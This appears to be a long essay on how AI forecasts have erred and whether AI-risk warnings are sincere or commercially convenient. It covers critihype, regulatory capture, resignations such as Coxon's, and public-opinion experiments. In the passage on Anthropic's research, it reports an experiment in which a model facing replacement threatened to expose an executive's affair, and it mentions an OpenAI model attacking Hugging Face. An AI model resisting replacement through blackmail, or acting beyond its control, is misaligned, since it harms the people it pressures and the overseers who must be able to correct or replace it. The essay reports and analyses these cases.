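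| Tomaso Poggio, 2014 | A machine will need at least 20 years of basic research to describe an image | Wrong; Google did it a month later |
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | Training on text will never teach a model that an object moves with the table it rests on | Wrong; models soon answered such questions |
| Gary Marcus, 2022 | GPT-4 will still make up facts | Right |

Three of the four bold predictions failed, and so did three of the four predictions of limits or delay. The equal score means little, because people remember and quote striking failures. The subjects of the failed predictions are more informative. The bold ones were about cars and hospitals, where a machine must cope with unusual cases and somebody is liable when it doesn't. The predictions of limits were about games, images and language, which a program can handle entirely on a computer. Researchers in the 2016 survey likewise expected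 too much of robots and too little of programs that write text and code, but they also expected too much of programs that play games.

Hinton also treated one of a radiologist's tasks as the whole job. Programs can match radiologists at finding some abnormalities, but radiologists also choose scans, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis. He had said that people should stop training radiologists, yet American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. That year Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing, though not the direction. Similarly, Google's cars were carrying passengers without a driver in part of Phoenix by 2020, so Urmson was more accurate about what a car could do than about where people could use one.

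Two of the failed predictions about limits are open to some dispute. Poggio denied that Google's system understood what it saw, and LeCun could say that answering a question about a table isn't the same as knowing how tables behave. Both replies may be reasonable, but they replace a claim anyone can test with one that is much harder to test.

Self-interest could explain errors in both groups. Musk was selling cars partly on the promise that they would soon drive themselves. LeCun was arguing for a different research programme, and the case for it depended on text being insufficient. Coulom's error is harder to explain this way, because he developed Go programs and might have gained by promising quick success.

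### The same test in climate science

Climate scientists had a similar argument earlier. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea levels by several metres. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, wrote in 2007 that those who called Mercer alarmist had seemed more authoritative and had done better with funders. He called the resulting caution scientific reticence. He also recalled a lawyer asking him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that seas could rise by more than a metre this century. Hansen couldn't immediately name one, although glaciologists had told him privately that they were deeply concerned.

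In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues looked for this reticence by comparing climate scientists' predictions with what happened. They found that the scientists, whom critics called alarmists, had more often predicted too little damage than too much, particularly in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Sea levels, for example, had risen faster than the IPCC's central projection, and Arctic summer ice had shrunk faster than most models predicted. Brysse and colleagues proposed that scientists err "on the side of least drama" because dramatic claims seem to violate their profession's norms of restraint and dispassion.

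Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that overprediction also happens, and their cases may not be typical. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected faster warming than the world then experienced, partly because greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate did not develop as assumed. In 2007 the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A later review by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found that most published model projections of global temperature since the 1970s had been accurate, especially after correcting for actual emissions, so the lean towards caution doesn't extend to global temperature, the field's most important number.

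The other objection is that fear of drama may not be what makes a forecast too low. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice because its scientists thought they didn't understand the process well enough to put a number on it. The range would therefore be too low if the ice sped up. Fear of drama could have influenced the decision to leave acceleration out, but so could an honest reluctance to invent a figure. Hansen illustrated the danger with a bolder scenario, in which ice sheets doubled their contribution to sea level every decade, but they have not kept to that pace so far.

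The closest parallel with AI is Hansen's private conversations, which resemble Stuart Russell's account of senior colleagues who shared his fears only in private. The institutions are less alike. An IPCC report needs agreement among many scientists, and its summary also needs agreement from governments, so the most cautious participants have unusual influence. No comparable body speaks for AI researchers, and AI companies can profit from dramatic claims about what their products can do.

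### Surprise without social pressure

Recent forecasts of AI performance on computer-based tests have been too low more often than too high, as expected under net deflation. But the errors may share a cause, which would make them weaker evidence than independent errors. If the errors in the tournament's four AI forecasts were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four being too low would be one in 16. If a single cause drove them all, such as language models improving faster than anyone foresaw, the chance would be one in two, and the four results would be little better as evidence than one.

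Honest forecasters can also repeat the same mistake for years because they misjudge a trend, without anyone putting pressure on them. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every four months. A forecaster who believes it doubles once a year will predict two hours for next year, when the answer will be eight. If she starts again from eight hours but still assumes yearly doubling, she will predict 16 hours for the following year, when the answer will be 64. Both predictions are too low by a factor of four.

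The confidential surveys favour this explanation, because their respondents underestimated AI progress in mathematics as badly as anyone speaking in public. Social pressure may still have played a part. A researcher who has heard colleagues mock AGI for ten years may sincerely come to think it is far away, and will then give the same slow forecast in public and in private. Comparing public and private forecasts would miss this influence, because the comparison can only reveal people who hide their beliefs.

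Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to score. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some recent ones. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

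Irving's estimate has no deadline, and people could argue for years over whether Williams's condition had been met. Hubinger's has a deadline, but extinction would leave nobody to check the estimate, and survival would be only weak evidence against it. For example, an observer might think two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another who puts it at 0.1%. After ten years without extinction, the observer should raise the chance that the second was right from 50% to only about 53%.

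Forecasters can still be scored on earlier steps towards harm. The volunteers Epoch AI studied gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from its models' chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge from medium to high during 2025, and it did. But accuracy on such questions may not show whose long-term warnings deserve trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

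## Who gains and who loses by warning about AI

Nobody can yet check warnings of an AI catastrophe against events, so many people judge them by asking who profits. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on social media that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views five days later. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and several critics replied that the warning worked as marketing whatever Coxon intended.

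### How a warning could pay

Some of these critics called the warnings criti-hype. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as Richard Seymour quotes him in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel mainly meant outside critics who believed a company's claims about its product but described the effects as terrible instead of wonderful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* borrows an example from the journalist Joseph Bernstein. People who blamed targeted messages on Facebook for Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory were also unintentionally telling advertisers that messages on Facebook change minds.

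In 2026, critics applied the idea to the AI companies' own staff. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that investors and customers will pay for such an expensive technology only if they think it is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. The Chinese news site ifeng reported a similar argument by Kirsten Korosec, an editor at TechCrunch. She said such a grave warning would normally lower a company's value, but AI investors may take danger as a sign of technical leadership.

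Warnings could also draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, suggests that people who hear warnings of extinction may suspect the companies of hiding copyright theft, bias and environmental damage. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists repeat insiders' estimates without asking where they come from.

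Fear might also help established companies get rules that keep out competitors. Political scientists use the term regulatory capture for an industry's control of the officials who are supposed to supervise it. *Against AI regulatory capture*, a 2026 column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which the airlines had captured and which did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. A large AI company could afford licences and safety tests that would ruin a start-up. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already leading to decisions that concentrate the industry and make it less transparent.

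Most of these critics don't accuse anyone of lying. Seymour says he does not doubt that Coxon believes what he says, and Serazio writes that the warnings are part of a sales pitch "intentional or not". Jones even calls the existential threat "very real", though he means AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure, not an apocalypse. Newport blames the laboratories' "ideological commitments to superintelligence" and wants them to focus on useful products, which is nearly the opposite of calling fear a sales technique. The more careful charge is that the companies benefit from what some of their staff sincerely believe. A company with thousands of employees can give a platform to those whose views already suit it, without having to invent a message.

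Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt the charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. If companies thought fear of extinction attracted ordinary customers, at least some of their advertisements would probably use it. The charge is more plausible for investors. But Korosec's colleague Sean O'Kane thought recent incidents, such as an OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, looked more like companies failing to control their own systems than like polished publicity.

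There is better evidence that Anthropic's researchers have tried to impress policymakers. In one well-known experiment, a model that was about to be replaced in a fictional company threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk. An experiment that researchers design to be memorable can still be sound if they explain how artificial the situation was, but it is a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

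The capture charge can be compared with a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic drafted and someone leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so many state laws that he did not find it clearly better than no bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative text and left out some things it wanted. He also said that Dario Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

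Replacing state laws with one federal law would save Anthropic trouble, but it might help a small rival even more, since the rival can less easily afford lawyers to help it comply with dozens of state laws. The draft is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to shut out competitors, and stronger evidence that it asked legislators for less than its public warnings seemed to call for.

### How reassurance could pay

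Companies can also profit by playing down the danger, because customers prefer products they think are safe and legislators who see no danger have less reason to regulate. Platformer reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a manifesto that, in Platformer's reading, redefines AI safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether people can control the systems.

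For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts by accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced many of the posts to an overlapping group that included the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups linked to the industry.

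Johnston found the posts by searching for keywords used in the attacks, so he can't show how typical they were of what the industry says. Some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to it, and a few were left-wing critics who dismissed safety fears as industry hype. But his evidence shows that people with money in AI worked to discredit the warnings, which would be odd if the warnings helped the whole industry.

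Critics outside the industry have interests too. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls science-fiction scenarios of AI catastrophe unhelpful because they don't point to realistic changes in policy. He discloses that he represents the plaintiffs in eight lawsuits over AI companies' use of copyrighted work. He could therefore benefit if the public paid more attention to copying.

### Scott Alexander's defence

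The blogger Scott Alexander, who had listed worried researchers in 2015, published *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* in October 2026. He rejects as "clearly false" the critics' claims that warnings about AI serve as marketing, distraction or regulatory capture (Alexander, 2026). He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the companies' leaders expressed the same fear before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

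For the first claim, he cites the concern respondents expressed in Katja Grace's 2024 survey. Most of them were academics with no company affiliation, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and notes that Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, is unworried and runs a $3 billion AI company.

| Speaker | Interest | Message about extinction or loss of control |
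|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaders | Shares in a company preparing to go public | The danger is grave, and everyone should slow down together |
| Meta | AI products and data centres | The main safety question is who holds power |
| LeCun | Runs an AI company | He isn't worried |
| Coxon | Gave up shares in Anthropic but holds some in OpenAI | The danger is grave |
| Butterick | Represents people suing AI companies | Such scenarios are unhelpful |
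| Academics in Grace's survey | Little to gain, since their answers are confidential | Over half put the risk at 10% or more |

Anthropic and Meta both develop AI and need people to think it is powerful, yet their messages about it are nearly opposite, so the desire to sell AI can't explain both. Each company's narrower interests might explain its message, since Anthropic has a reputation for caution to maintain and Meta wants permission to build data centres. But an explanation that changes with each company is hard to refute.

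Grace's respondents are the best evidence in the table because they gain nothing from Anthropic's share price by answering a confidential survey. Ball might reply that they had come to believe the industry's account of AI. That reply is less convincing for Grace's 2016 survey, in which many researchers were already concerned, years before Anthropic existed.

However, Alexander doesn't show that outside experts are "just as" concerned, because he gives no comparable figure for company staff. The hundreds of employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show that concern is common inside the companies, but not what share of their colleagues agree. Hinton is also an imperfect example of an outsider, since he worked at Google until 2023. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that companies invented the fear, but not to determine whether they amplify it.

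### Believers who built the companies

Alexander's second argument is strongest for Amodei. In October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. The record of their discussion is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped AI organisations could cooperate instead of racing.

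That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. So at least one executive with a strong interest in selling AI didn't see talk of catastrophe as a way to sell it.

People who believed early in AI's power and danger may have selected themselves into the industry, though Amodei clearly didn't invent his fear for a share sale in 2026. Someone who expected little from AI in 2013 had no reason to start an AI company, while someone who thought it would be both powerful and dangerous had two reasons, to profit from it and to build it before less careful people did. Seymour notes that fear of catastrophe was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. In a discussion that Akash started on an effective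 altruism forum, a commenter complained that the leaders of the race to build AGI were "all AI Safety companies".

This selection makes the warnings more sincere but less informative. If worried people were more likely to join AI companies, the companies would employ many worried people even if nothing they saw there had frightened them. Outsiders therefore learn more from people whose opinions changed after they saw new systems, as Hinton's forecast did, than from people who were already convinced when they arrived.

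Self-interest may also influence the remedy a person chooses more than the danger he sees. According to paddo, Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone can conclude that development should stop, or that he should build it first and more carefully. The second conclusion lets him keep his company. Amodei may be right that a careful company should stay in front, but the sincerity of his fear isn't evidence for that.

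Some evidence also supports Alexander's third argument, that the plots would be stupid. Johnston says many lawmakers began calling for regulation after Coxon's posts, and Serazio describes AI as already deeply unpopular. The slowdown Amodei proposed would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals.

Warnings that hurt the AI industry can still help one company in it. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI and the most cautious company gets 30% of it. If its warnings reduce total spending by 5% but raise its share to 35%, its revenue still rises from $30 billion to about $33 billion. Companies also misjudge their own interests, so one might have tried this strategy even if it was a bad one. Serazio points out that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after the alarming open letters of 2023. That suggests the warnings did little commercial damage, though AI also improved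 so much in those years that investors had other reasons to invest.

### What giving up shares can prove

Claims are easy to make, so observers look for a costly signal, a statement or act that is credible because the speaker stands to lose something by it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its non-disparagement terms, although by Alexander's account this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped those terms, but the signal is no weaker for it, because its strength depends on what he expected to lose when he refused.

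Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He could have waited for them and then published the same posts. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years, presumably with their shares secured.

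He still holds shares in OpenAI, where he used to work, so he could still profit from his extinction warnings if such warnings raise the value of every leading AI company. But he also accused OpenAI of recklessness, which someone trying to protect an investment would be unlikely to do.

People who give up money to warn about AI can gain in other ways. Kokotajlo started a non-profit that warns about AI, and Coxon became famous within a day. People may also gain friends and standing by resigning if their circles admire it. But neither man could have counted on these rewards, and few people would risk a fortune for a view they thought was false.

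Employees who give up their shares to warn about AI are probably sincere, but their sacrifice doesn't show that they are right. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of sincerely worried employees would give up their shares to speak, compared with 1% of those who are only pretending to be worried. An observer who first thought an employee equally likely to be sincere or pretending should become about 95% sure that one who gives up shares is sincere.

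Suppose 30% of a company's researchers would believe AI was on course for catastrophe if it was, and 20% would believe it even if it wasn't, perhaps because they joined already worried. An observer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and then learns for certain that one randomly chosen researcher is a believer, should raise it only to about 14%. Someone who resigns isn't even randomly chosen. In a company with thousands of employees, at least one believer would probably resign whether or not the danger was real.

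Resignations can be hard to interpret even when they are sincere. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned after the company released Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* describes his letter as cryptic. He cited conflicts of values and warned of several global crises, so readers could not easily tell what he expected AI itself to do.

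Staying in a job is even harder to interpret as a sign of what someone believes about AI risk. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says that anyone who accepts the danger will naturally ask why people who sincerely believe in it continue at full speed, and whether they are "some kind of death cult". Alexander opposes making immediate resignation the main strategy, and wants to leave room for careful companies to build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. Whoever is right, someone who is frightened but believes Alexander's argument can stay, and so can someone who isn't frightened and likes the salary.

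### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

An organisation's message about AI can vary even when no one changes employer. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

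In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported this under the headline "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases".

Both statements could be accurate. If each new model took 30% more research work than the last, and AI did all of the extra work, the laboratory's progress would stay steady instead of slowing. AI would then be a major factor in the laboratory's gains even though they had not sped up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of more recent work than the October report covered.

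The emphasis still suited each setting. A steady pace reassures people who fear that AI development is running out of control, while self-improvement is an impressive explanation for a run of new products. The two accounts give very different impressions of how close the field was to automating itself. The mixed hypothesis predicts this difference, but this is only one pair of statements, and the report's writers and Kavukcuoglu may simply have held different views.

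### How audiences react

Researchers who worry about their reputations are guessing how people will react to what they say. A few experiments have tested how the public reacts.

*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), by John Kotcher and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,235 Americans each read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from a plain report of a finding to support for a particular policy. People found him less credible only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. They found him about equally credible in the other five cases, including when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. None of the statements significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

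The public seems to accept more outspokenness from scientists than many of them expect, although endorsing a specific, disputed remedy can hurt a scientist's credibility. An AI researcher who says that a danger deserves attention may therefore risk less than one who demands a ban on new data centres. The comparison with climate science is loose, because Americans had heard climate warnings for decades, and "AI could kill everyone" is a stranger claim than anything the scientist in Kotcher's study said.

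Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained the larger worry.

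This is strong evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which fear of extinction drives other fears out of people's minds. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, because a person answering a survey can be very concerned about everything, but space on front pages and the number of committee hearings are limited.

Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

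Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly affect a theme's score. Mental health, for example, scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

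The method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. It also measures only what people find compelling, not whether they later sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action, so the top result is less impressive than it looks.

The public reaction to Coxon's resignation seems to differ from the 2025 test result, but the two are compatible. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had over the past year. The 2025 test used short messages, without a dramatic resignation or weeks of news coverage, and people can come to see an issue as important and still do nothing about it.

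Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, although they write as members of the AI safety community who were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". This advice could itself distort what the public hears. A campaigner who follows it will express less concern about extinction than she feels, even if nobody has ever ridiculed her. Someone counting her public statements would mistake her tactics for a lack of concern.

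None of these experiments measured the reaction of colleagues, employers or funders, who have more power over a researcher's career than the public does. The evidence on their reactions is still mostly anecdotal. Some AI researchers objected to Nick Bostrom's invitation to speak in 2016, and under OpenAI's old exit terms, departing employees risked losing vested equity if they criticized the company. But by 2026, a researcher at Anthropic could warn of extinction and have the chief executive largely agree.

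Political opponents and commentators can be much harsher. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) compares AI safety researchers to drone bloggers with "creative facial hair" who are paid to worry about superintelligent dogs. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". A researcher who hopes to advise his administration has a stronger reason to keep quiet about extinction than one who only wants the public's trust.
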